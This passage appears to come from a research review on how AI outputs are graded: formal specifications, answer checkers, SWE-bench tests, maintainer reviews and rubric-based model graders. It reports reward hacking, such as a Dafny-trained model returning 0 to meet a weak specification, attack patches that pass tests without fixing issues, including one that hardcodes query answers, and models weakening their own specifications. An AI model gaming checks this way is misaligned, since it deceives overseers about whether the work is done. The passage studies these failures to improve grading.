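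Of the 80 faulty specifications, 48 expressed the idea incorrectly in Lean. The most common mistake was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For example, "if the list is not empty, the output is its largest item" becomes "the list is not empty, and the output is its largest item", which no program can satisfy when the list is empty.

The three systems proved programs correct against 34, 33 and 24 of the faulty specifications, so a successful proof is poor evidence that the specification is right. Comparing two specifications can also mislead. CLEVER treats them as equivalent if exactly the same programs satisfy both, which is trivially true when no program can satisfy either, and two of the equivalence proofs in the audit succeeded this way. For another 13 problems, the human-written specification was reasonable but the English description allowed a different reading, so a model could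 fail without making a mistake.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues found similar faults in mathematics. They ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems, and got 4,833 findings. They had a machine-checked proof of a defect for 398 of these, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem or a set of assumptions that contradict each other. The other findings are warnings, and one faulty problem can appear in several versions, so the totals do not give an error rate. Many warnings concern Lean's conventions for arithmetic. In Lean, 2 − 3 and 2/0 both equal 0 for natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook can change its meaning. The English statement of one problem had two variables swapped, so even a faithful translation into Lean would have been wrong.

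Agarwal and colleagues tested how well models write specifications, using 581 problems from the programming competition site Codeforces. Nobody can compare *R<sub>F</sub>* with *R<sub>I</sub>* in full, so the researchers turned each specification into a runnable program and tried it on inputs and outputs known to be right or wrong. Many of the wrong ones came from "hacks", inputs that competitors had devised to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, passed every test on 77.8% of the problems, and the next two scored 57.8% and 51.1%. These figures may somewhat overstate the models' ability, since a faulty specification can pass a limited set of tests. The models are no longer the latest, though, and newer ones would probably do better.

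GPT-5.3 Codex scored 77% at writing specifications when the tests included only valid inputs and correct outputs, but 58% when they also included invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Many of its specifications were therefore too weak to rule these out. The model could often solve problems it could not specify. In a group of 187 problems where its specification was wrong, it wrote a correct program for 153. On longer tasks, too, a model's skill at doing the work may be a poor guide to its ability to define good work.

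Asking a model to review the specification helps, but it misses many errors. When GPT-5.3 Codex judged 191 of its own faulty specifications, it marked 49 as correct. Amster and colleagues suggest one reason is that a model that has seen the request tends to read the specification as if it matched. Their tool, claimcheck, therefore has one model translate the specification into English without seeing the request. A second model then compares the translation with the request. In one example, the request was to remove the first item of a list, but the specification described removing the last. The first model translated the specification accurately, and the second noticed the mismatch.

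The test used 3,234 pairs of requests and specifications in four formal languages. About a third of the pairs contained harmless rewrites, so that a judge could not score well just by spotting edits. The score averages the share of faithful specifications that the judge accepts and the share of unfaithful ones that it catches. A single model asked directly scored 79.6 to 84.0, depending on the language, and claimcheck scored 87.9 to 93.1. Part of claimcheck's gain came from hints in its instructions. A model asked directly with the same hints scored only 4 to 6 points lower.

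A stronger judge reduces the advantage further. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 91.4 to 94.8 when asked directly, and a variant of claimcheck added at most about 4 points. So detection seems to improve with better models, at least for short specifications with planted errors. Errors that arise naturally in long specifications may be harder to find.

### Training a model against a verifier

Reinforcement learning makes weak specifications a bigger problem because it rewards the model for satisfying them in the easiest way. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Max Tan (2026) trained a small model to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. A program earned a reward of 1 if it verified and 0.1 if it only compiled. It earned nothing if the model changed the specification or switched verification off. The average reward on held-out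 problems rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581.

Some of that gain was reward hacking. One problem described a packing task, but its specification required only that the result be at least zero, and the model wrote a program that returned 0. In another, the specification contained a function that computed the answer, and the model's program called it. The verifier correctly accepted both programs because they met their specifications.

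Max Tan then used a language model to rate all 2,334 Dafny problems in the benchmark that the training problems came from. Only 1,149 had specifications that seemed reasonably faithful, did not give away too much of the solution and were not trivial. In a new run on those problems, the held-out reward peaked at 0.247. The filter also removed easy problems, and Tan looked closely at the outputs for only five problems in the first run, so we can't tell how much of the original gain was hacking.

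Automatically formalizing ordinary answers has the same weakness. Gupta and Joshi report on a training method that translates a model's answers into formal statements and then tries to prove them. Its precision was 84.5%, so about 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

### The Yang–Mills review

In October 2026, OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical theory. A committee of five outside experts reviewed it. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported on 3 November that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and comparing the formal proof with the informal account of it.

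According to Douglas and colleagues, the theorem that OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. This weakness had been found by 25 November. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them, so the result stands. The committee also judged that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, and proof checkers do not check attribution.

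This was close to the best case for formal verification. The claim was mathematical, physicists had studied the theory for decades, and five leading experts were willing to spend weeks on the statement. *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport* (2026), a physics paper that examines a different claimed proof, predicts that such reviews will become routine. It recommends that physicists check how the formal statement corresponds to the physical claim and work through enough of the key steps to understand what the proof does.

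### Which parts of an open-ended task can be formalized

Developers can formalize a property if they can define it exactly in terms of things a program can represent. Many open-ended tasks have some properties like this. For the report on a factory's delays, they might include:

| Kind of property | Example |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | The delays for each machine add up to the stated total |
| Data types | Every delay has a machine number from the factory's list, and its end time is later than its start time |
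| Conservation | Units started equal units finished, units scrapped and units still in progress |
| Access rights | The program that compiled the report read only the files it had permission to read |

A short program can check properties like these directly in any one report. A proof is more useful when the same software will produce thousands of reports, because one proof can cover them all in advance.

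Even so, these properties concern the records, which may not match what happened in the factory. If a worker logs a breakdown as routine maintenance, the report can satisfy all four properties and still give the wrong cause for the delay. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, by Puxue Tan (2026), makes this point with a 1997 argument by the software researchers Zave and Jackson that meeting a specification satisfies the real requirement only if certain facts about the world also hold.

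Nobody has an exact definition of "a useful report". Usefulness depends on what the manager already knows and which decisions are still open. Developers could require that a report name at least three causes and cite a record for each, but a useless report can meet that requirement too. They could also formalize "this model grader gives the report top marks", but proving it would establish only the grade, which they could find out by running the grader. Where competent experts disagree about whether a report is useful, any exact definition has to settle the dispute arbitrarily.

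The practical approach is to divide the work. Puxue Tan split the structural analysis of a wing spar, the main beam of an aircraft wing, into 17 units and chose a suitable kind of check for each. A design program written by AI passed all 23 of its automatic checks on the first attempt. The computed stresses also looked acceptable, but there was too little evidence that the simulation was fine-grained enough to trust some of them, so those criteria were left to human judgment. This is a single case run by Tan, who also created the framework, so it illustrates the approach but doesn't show how well it works in general.

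Donaldson is working on verified software for running language models. Its specification is unusually clean because a model computes each next piece of text by a well-defined mathematical function. A proof could establish that the software computes that function correctly for every input, but not that the resulting text is a good research report, because the function doesn't define what makes a report good.

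### Does cheaper formalization solve the problem?

Models have greatly reduced the human work that formal verification requires, so one might expect developers to formalize far more of what they now grade by other means. That work used to be prohibitive. Donaldson cites the operating-system kernel seL4, whose 8,700 lines of code needed around 165,000 lines of proof, or about 19 per line of code. Automated projects can now produce large numbers of proofs with little human work. In *Lean Squad*, Syme (2026) reports more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems about three real codebases. The number of theorems is weak evidence by itself, since many could be trivial, but the project also found real bugs in a drone autopilot.

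The results on CLEVER also support this view. In the benchmark's original evaluation, the best systems succeeded on one of the 161 problems from start to finish. In the audit by Sosso and colleagues, the best system succeeded on 59 under the same criterion, and faults in the benchmark caused much of the remaining shortfall. That system also wrote a specification that seemed valid for 98.8% of the problems, although this figure relies largely on the system's own judgment and pools several rounds of attempts. AI systems also found the 80 faulty specifications that the human authors had missed, so they can help check specifications as well as write them.

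The optimistic view therefore seems mostly right for short programs with clear descriptions, but this evidence does not carry over to long open-ended tasks. Each CLEVER problem is a single function, and the specifications in the claimcheck experiments are short enough to read at a glance. A long project may need hundreds of definitions that depend on one another, and a mistake in any of them can change what the final theorem means. Proofs that are easy to produce do little to reduce the work of reviewing those definitions, as the Yang–Mills committee found.

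Amster and colleagues note that when one model writes both the specification and the program, rewarding it for verified code can teach it to weaken the specification. They describe AlphaVerus, which guards against this by trying to write a trivial program that satisfies each specification. For example, a sorting specification is too weak if a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. This check catches the crudest cases, but a specification can rule out every trivial program and still accept a subtly wrong one. It is safer to settle the specification before training and keep it out of the model's control.

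Easier formalization should let developers prove more about the factory report's totals, records and file access, but they would still lack a definition of a useful report. Most software projects also lack a complete specification, so developers usually grade software by running it on chosen inputs and checking the results.

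## Automatic tests and answer checks

When there is no proof to check, a program can still grade an output by comparing its answer with a known one or by running a test suite. Both methods take little enough compute to use on every attempt in a training run. Answer checks mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Tests can reject correct code or accept incorrect code, and they don't measure some qualities that matter to the people who work with the code.

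### Comparing a final answer with a reference

An answer checker has to find the final answer in the model's text, put it in a standard form and compare it with the reference. If any of these steps fails, a correct answer gets no reward, as when a checker treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different.

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) measures how often checkers reject correct answers. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their mathematical meaning, such as adding a period or a space. Any rejection is therefore a false negative, so nobody had to judge cases by hand. Four widely used checkers accepted 53.8%, 79.9%, 87.3% and 95.2% of the rewrites in the formats they claim to handle. The two lowest figures came from two settings of the same software library.

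Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the rejections in the library's default setting. The checker with the 87.3% score never rejected an equivalent answer that it could process, but it returned no verdict on the rest. In training, a missing verdict would have the same effect as a rejection if the software scored it as zero.

That checker also produced false positives, because it accepted any number within 0.01% of the reference answer. The permitted error is 0.5 for a reference of 5,000, so the checker rejects 5,001, but it rises to 1 for a reference of 10,000, so the checker accepts 10,001. Xin found that, among the answers the checker could process, it accepted no off-by-one errors when the reference was below 10,000 and all of them when the reference was 10,000 or more.

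Xin's percentages are not error rates for real training runs, since models do not produce these rewrites in the same proportions. Gupta and Joshi report that on mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct, but the checkers accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they accept 35% to 58% of correct answers. Most of the errors are rejections of correct answers because a checker accepts only forms it recognizes, and a wrong answer rarely matches the reference.

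An answer check needs a reference answer, or at least a single expected result, as in a final-state comparison. A software change usually has neither, so developers test what the code does.

### How tests grade a software change

A common source of coding tasks is the history of real projects. The benchmark SWE-bench, released in 2023, collects issues (bug reports and feature requests) that developers of 12 open-source Python projects have already resolved. For each issue it also has the pull request that resolved it, which is a proposed change to the code, usually with new tests. The model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch, meaning a set of edits. The grader then runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen:

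- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the original fix. They check that the patch does what the issue asked for.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the original fix. They check that the patch has not broken anything else.

A patch counts as correct only if it passes every test. In 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 of these problems that software engineers had screened for unfair tests. Passing the fail-to-pass tests means that a patch gives the expected results on the tested inputs, and those expected results come from one developer's solution. In its announcement, OpenAI overstated this by writing that passing these tests means that the edit solves the issue.

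A small task shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the model must write a function that returns the two machines with the most total delay time in a factory's log. The original developer's program adds up each machine's delays and breaks ties by listing first the machine that appears earlier in the log. The task description does not mention ties. In the table, "B 50" means machine B lost 50 minutes.

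| Log | Expected result | Original program | Valid program that breaks ties the other way | Wrong program that ranks machines by their longest single delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie test: B 50, A 30, C 30 | B, A | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Simple test: B 50, C 30, A 10 | B, C | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Repeat test: B 50, A 30, A 30 | A, B | Pass | Pass | Fail |

A suite with only the tie test and the simple test rejects the valid program and accepts the wrong one. The tie test is too strict because it enforces a choice that the description left open. The two tests also cover too little, because no machine appears twice in either log. Developers could fix both problems by letting the tie test accept either A or C in second place and by adding the repeat test.

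Real benchmarks have the same faults. One SWE-bench Verified problem asks for a change that lets a diagram tool read Python's type hints. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the developer created but the description never mentions, so a correct patch without a function of that name fails. Another problem takes its tests from a pull request that fixed three issues, but its description covers only one.

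*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of tests that check too little. The task is to add a cache, which stores data for quick reuse, but the tests check only what happens when something goes wrong. A patch can pass even if its storage function does nothing and its retrieval function always reports failure.

### How common over-strict tests are

OpenAI's February 2026 audit covered 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, those that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%:

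- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests enforced details of one particular implementation.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked functions that the description did not ask for.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI chose these problems because a model struggled with them, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably much lower. Even if none of the other 362 problems were flawed, the rate would still be about 16%.

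Over-strict tests can also reward models for remembering existing code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. It passed because it had information about the original fix that a skilled programmer might not have.

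OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks, and audited that as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter screened all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 for closer review. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of the 731 (27.4%) to be broken, and panels of five engineers put the number at 249 (34.1%). Neither group closely reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both could have missed defects there. The faults fell into four main types:

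| Fault | Likely grading error |
|---|---|
| Tests enforce implementation details that the description does not specify | Rejects valid patches |
| The description omits requirements that the tests enforce | Rejects valid patches |
| The description misleads the model or contradicts the tests | Rejects patches that follow the description |
| Tests cover too little of the requested feature | Accepts incomplete patches |

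The engineers chose tests that checked too little as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and no longer recommends it.

Dan and colleagues set out to repair it. They call a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the review, and the project repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, or 66%. This is far more than OpenAI's 30%, partly because 247 of the 480 had faults in the grading software or the environment where the code runs.

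When a test demanded something that the description left out, the engineers usually added it to the description and left the test unchanged. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, then implemented the new description. They kept the repair only if the second engineer's solution passed. In one group of 27 tasks with repaired descriptions, every system tested had failed 18 before the repair, and all the frontier systems solved 15 after it. On the repaired benchmark, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of tasks. Many failures that looked like limits of the models were therefore grading errors.

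These repairs shrink the set of acceptable outputs until it matches what the tests accept. In the factory example, the description would now say how to break ties. This is fine for a benchmark but less useful for open-ended work, where a user often wants to leave such choices to the model and would be happy with many different results.

### How often tests accept wrong patches

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, tested whether a language model could write patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests without solving the issue. The sample was the first 50 problems in the dataset, minus one whose original fix failed in Rajan's setup, and all 49 came from two of the benchmark's 12 projects. The model saw the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the original fix. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the original fix on further inputs,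 and counted the patch as a successful attack only if the two behaved differently.

Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 11 of the 49 problems (22.4%). The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 57.8% over three runs. One of the successful patches applied its security settings only to the exact file names used in the test.

Gupta and Joshi cite an older figure of 28.5% from the same project. Rajan has since corrected it, because on three of the 14 problems in the original count the supposed attack was the correct fix. A patch that passes the tests is evidence of weak tests only if someone also shows that the patch is wrong.

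Even the corrected figures may be too high, because a patch can behave differently from the original fix and still be valid. Counting only differences on inputs described in the issue lowers the rates to 8.2% and 21.8%. The attacks show that a wrong patch can pass, but they provide little evidence of how often models submit one when trying to solve the problem.

Estimates of that second rate vary widely. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 4,487 passing attempts by frontier models on five coding benchmarks. For each attempt, an AI agent looked for requirements that the patch might violate and wrote tests for them. A second agent threw out any test that demanded more than the task description did. By this standard, 34.4% of the passing attempts were wrong. The rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 43.5% on DeepSWE, even though DeepSWE's creators wrote its tests to avoid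 such weaknesses. Rajan checked 1,344 passing patches on a newer version of DeepSWE and confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong.

The two audits covered different attempts, but much of the gap probably comes from how they define "wrong". Yao and colleagues include requirements that the description and existing code only imply. Rajan counts a patch as wrong only if it behaves differently on a stated requirement and three separate model reviews agree, which makes 0.9% a lower bound. Both audits rely on language models for the final judgment. The true rate may well lie between the two, but finding it would take agreement on what each description requires.

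### What maintainers reject

Tests check behavior, but a project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into it, also have to read and extend the code. METR (2026) compared test results with maintainers' judgments in a study published in March. Four active maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, most of which had passed the tests. The pull requests covered 95 issues and came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each one. METR did not tell them who or what had written it.

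The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the models scored 24.2 percentage points higher with tests than with maintainers after this adjustment, and 34.9 points higher without it. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

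The adjustment assumes that maintainers judge human and AI patches equally strictly. If they recognized some of the old human patches and judged them more leniently, the baseline is too high and the adjusted gap is overstated. The maintainers rated the average human patch about 90% of the way to mergeable, which suggests that many of their objections to human patches were minor.

Some AI patches failed review because they did not solve the issue or broke other code. Better tests could in principle have caught these faults. Other patches worked, but the maintainers rejected them for poor code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's standards. No test of behavior can detect this, because a clumsy program and a clear one can give identical results on every input. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

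Human developers usually revise their work after feedback, but the models had only one attempt. METR therefore does not claim that they were incapable of producing mergeable patches, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. Newer models may also do better. These caveats weaken the study as evidence about what AI can do, but they matter less for its finding that patches passed the tests but still needed work.

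An earlier METR study gives some idea of how much work. In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* described an experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of the patches by hand and found none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, with these faults:

| Fault | Patches, out of the 4 that passed |
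|---|---|
| Too few tests of their own | 4 |
| Missing or incorrect documentation | 3 |
| Formatting or similar errors | 3 |
| Other problems of code quality | 2 |
| Requested function missing or incorrect | 1 |

METR estimated that a passing patch would take 26 minutes to fix on average, while the original developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours per task. Apart from the missing or incorrect functions, these faults were about as common in patches that failed the tests. Passing the tests therefore seems to be a weak sign of quality, though four patches is a very small sample.

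The choice of grader also greatly affects measured time horizons. In an appendix to the 2026 study, METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes on SWE-bench Verified when tests graded its work and about 8 minutes when maintainers did. Both figures are rough because most of the benchmark's tasks are similar in length.

METR found much less evidence of over-strict tests than OpenAI did. Maintainers reviewing for METR examined 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. One reason is that OpenAI selected problems that a model had repeatedly failed to solve. Another is that OpenAI asked whether a problem's tests could reject a valid patch, while METR asked whether they had rejected one, so METR's count would not include over-strict tests that had rejected only invalid patches.

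Maintainers' decisions are an imperfect standard too. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), an analysis of 717 pull requests submitted by AI agents, found that merge decisions partly reflect a project's workflow. METR reduced this problem by asking maintainers to judge each patch in a controlled review and give their reasons.

### Why better tests do not complete the check

Better tests help. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for less common programming languages, includes repairs to tests that were too strict and tests that were too lenient. One test had required a program to store text in a particular data format. After the repair, three patches by a Claude Opus model passed. Another test had checked only five types of error, and its replacement rejected an incomplete patch that the original had accepted.

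Even careful repair leaves gaps. After the 404 hours of review, Rajan attacked 100 of the 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2 and found wrong patches that passed the tests for 23 of them. One task called for a program that rewrites database queries, but the attacking model instead supplied a table of the 16 queries in the tests and their answers.

We can describe the problem in terms of the acceptable set. Each test accepts some set of outputs, and a suite of *m* tests accepts only the outputs that belong to all of those sets:

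$$A = A_1 \cap A_2 \cap \dots \cap A_m$$

Adding a test can only shrink *A*. A test that checks something every acceptable output must do can remove false positives without creating false negatives, but a test that checks something optional creates false negatives. Without a list of the acceptable outputs, developers cannot confirm which kind of test they have written. They can only try it on outputs they already know are correct, and they often have only one such output.

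Yao and colleagues address this by requiring that a new test check a requirement in the task description and that the original solution pass it. In the factory example, the repeat test meets both conditions. The original program also passes the tie test, but that test fails the first condition because the description does not cover ties.

A computer can check whether the original solution passes the tests, and this is worth doing. When Rajan had a model write tests to block successful attacks, 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result rejected the original fix. Deciding whether the description requires what a test checks takes judgment, and a long description of an open-ended task leaves plenty of room for disagreement.

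It is also hard to predict how an attempt will go wrong. Yao and colleagues compared their audit with SWE-ABS, a method that strengthens a task's tests before any attempts are examined. On three benchmarks, SWE-ABS caught only 9.9% of the attempts that the audit had judged wrong. The audit did better because it wrote tests for each patch after reading it, but the paper's cost figures imply that this cost about $9 per passing attempt. That is affordable for a benchmark but expensive for a training run, which may grade a vast number of attempts.

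For a research report, developers usually have no code to run and no original solution to try new tests on. They can still grade the report against a rubric, and they can grade the style and documentation of a software change the same way.

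## Rubrics and model graders

A rubric breaks the question "is this report good?" into smaller ones that a grader, usually a language model, can answer one at a time. This lets developers reward open-ended work, but the grader can misapply the rubric, or the rubric can omit something that matters.

### From criteria to a reward

Chen and colleagues classify rubrics by how finely they divide quality. An analytic rubric scores several dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity. An atomic rubric consists only of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a report names the machine with the longest delay.

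Experts can write the criteria, as physicians did for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations. Expert time is expensive, so developers often have a language model write a rubric for each task. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions in *Rubrics as Rewards*. For each question, they gave the model a reference answer, and it wrote 7 to 20 criteria, labeling each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. A Pitfall criterion describes a likely mistake and is worded so that an output earns credit for avoiding it.

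A second model, the grader, then decides whether the output meets each criterion. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here *x* is the task, *y* is the output and *k* is the number of criteria. *c<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if the grader judges that the output meets criterion *j* and 0 otherwise, and *w<sub>j</sub>* is the criterion's weight. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by hand at 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. With a single criterion, the formula reduces to a pass-or-fail check.

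Suppose the grader judges a report on a factory's delays as follows:

| Criterion | Label | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies a worn bearing in machine B as the main cause | Essential | 1.0 | No |
| Cites a maintenance record for each cause | Important | 0.7 | Yes |
| Includes a table of delays by machine | Optional | 0.3 | Yes |
| Avoids blaming the operators without evidence | Pitfall | 0.9 | Yes |

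The reward is 1.9 / 2.9, or about 0.66, even though the report gets the main cause wrong. The weights determine how much such a failure lowers the reward.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried holistic scoring. The grader receives the same criteria and labels but gives the whole output one score from 1 to 10, which the software rescales to between 0 and 1. Nobody has to choose numerical weights, but it is harder to tell why an output got its score.

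One study trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, using GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Holistic scoring with a rubric worked best overall. Compared with a grader that scored from 1 to 10 without a rubric, it gave relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

A further experiment on HealthBench questions compared what the grader saw during training:

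| What the grader saw | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A human-written rubric | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone provided about two-thirds of the improvement. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question.

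GPT-4o-mini also graded the trained models' HealthBench answers, so some of the measured gain may come from learning what that grader accepts. This is less of a concern for GPQA-Diamond, where each question has a known right answer.

### Comparing outputs and searching for faults

Grading an output on its own requires the grader to apply the same standard every time. An alternative is to compare two outputs. In *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a model lists the important differences between two outputs, then writes weighted criteria for that pair. It scores the comparison on each criterion from −2 to 2, and a program computes the weighted average. Ordinary programs separately check requirements such as word limits.

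Comparing every pair in a group of 16 attempts would take 120 comparisons. Jia and colleagues instead pick one attempt at random and compare the other 15 with it. The method beat earlier reward models on four benchmarks of preference judgments and improved the models trained with it. However, a comparison can only show which of two outputs is better, and both may be unacceptable.

Another approach treats an output as correct only if it meets every criterion. One failed criterion is then enough to reject it, so a grader that can find the failure doesn't need to check the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, train a second model, the critic, to look for it:

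1. The model being trained writes an output.
2. The critic proposes one criterion that the output probably fails, such as a claim that may be false.
3. An external validator checks the claim against Wikipedia, or runs the test if the output is code.
4. If the output fails, training rewards the critic. If it passes, training rewards the model that wrote it.

On eight-sentence biographies, 88.9% of the facts in the output of a model trained with RLAC were correct, compared with 86.7% for a method that checked every fact. RLAC needed about 77,000 checks during training, and the other method needed about 439,000. Both percentages come from the automatic fact checker that also supplied the rewards, so they may not account for errors it does not detect.

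The critic reduces the work of checking, but it still needs a reliable validator. A birth date can be checked against Wikipedia, but there is no similar source for whether a factory report is useful, so the validator would have to be a person or another model grader.

### How accurate model graders are

The best model graders judge clear criteria about as accurately as trained people do. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 cases, each consisting of an output, one criterion and a human verdict. A grader's score is the average of the share of met criteria it accepts and the share of unmet criteria it rejects, so random guessing scores 50.

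| | Research reports | Records of coding work |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens (short pieces of text) | 7,100 | 49,400 |
| Best model | 94.7 | 89.4 |
| Median model | 90.0 | 79.3 |
| Worst model | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Human annotators | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The coding records are longer, and the evidence for a verdict can be scattered across many steps. In one example, the grader had to judge whether an assistant had kept its hidden instructions secret. The assistant refused to paste a secret key but revealed a hidden rule when explaining why. The grader detected the refusal and wrongly accepted the output.

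These scores are probably too optimistic for open-ended work, because Peng and colleagues removed ambiguous or subjective criteria. Graders do worse on cases hard enough to divide them. In *RubricEval* (2026), four graders were right 96.6% of the time when they all agreed. On disputed criteria, accuracy was only 85.4%, even after two more models had reviewed the graders' reasoning. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) examined 378 disputed judgments about citations, which a person then settled. Individual graders matched the person's verdict 38% to 85% of the time on whether a source was relevant, and 43% to 67% on whether it supported the claim.

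Experts also disagree with each other, which limits how closely any grader can match them. On the professional tasks in *PRBench* (2025), most of the models tested agreed with experts about as well as two experts agreed with each other. But *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found that three model graders were much stricter than experts. The graders agreed with 89% to 98% of the experts' judgments that an output failed a criterion, but with only 22% to 49% of their judgments that it met one, perhaps because the graders gave less credit for partly meeting a criterion.

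Other model graders are too lenient. Gupta and Joshi conclude that graders generally lean toward accepting answers, and cite one that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on a mathematics benchmark and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. In *ComplexIF* (2026), three graders gave the same responses average pass rates of 61.2%, 64.3% and 68.1%.

GRPO uses only the differences between scores, so a grader's strictness affects it only if that strictness varies between attempts. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes training runs in which GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model applied the same rubrics. A filter for disagreement removed about a quarter of the 25,600 attempts, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher score in 99.6% of the removed attempts. Its extra leniency must have varied between attempts, because a constant difference would have made the filter remove either all of them or none.

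Combining graders helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors, *φ*, was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes for *k* graders:

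$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\varphi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

A majority vote of the nine graders was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent voters with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine graders agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases. Adding similar graders cannot raise the effective number of independent votes above 1/*φ*, or about 2.6, where *φ* is the average correlation between graders' errors.

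Kohli found a similar result for preferences between two outputs, but did not test rubrics. Some of the shared "errors" may also be reasonable readings that most annotators did not choose. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat agreement between models as proof. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model rewrite the criteria on which a panel of five graders disagreed. This increased agreement among the graders more than rewriting arbitrary criteria did, but did not bring them closer to human annotators.

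All these tests use fixed outputs, whereas the outputs in a training run change as the model learns what the grader accepts. Gupta and Joshi report that one grader without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong outputs but only 17% of a stronger model's. A grader's accuracy before training may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy later.

### When training exploits the grader

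Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tracked these errors during training. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions, each with its own rubric. In each field, one run used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B.

A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as the reference grader. It applied the same rubrics to the same outputs, but training did not use its scores. Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong grader agreed on about 92% in both fields.

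Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues identified the criteria that the training grader had newly credited since the previous check. They then calculated the share of these credits, by weight, that all three panel models rejected:

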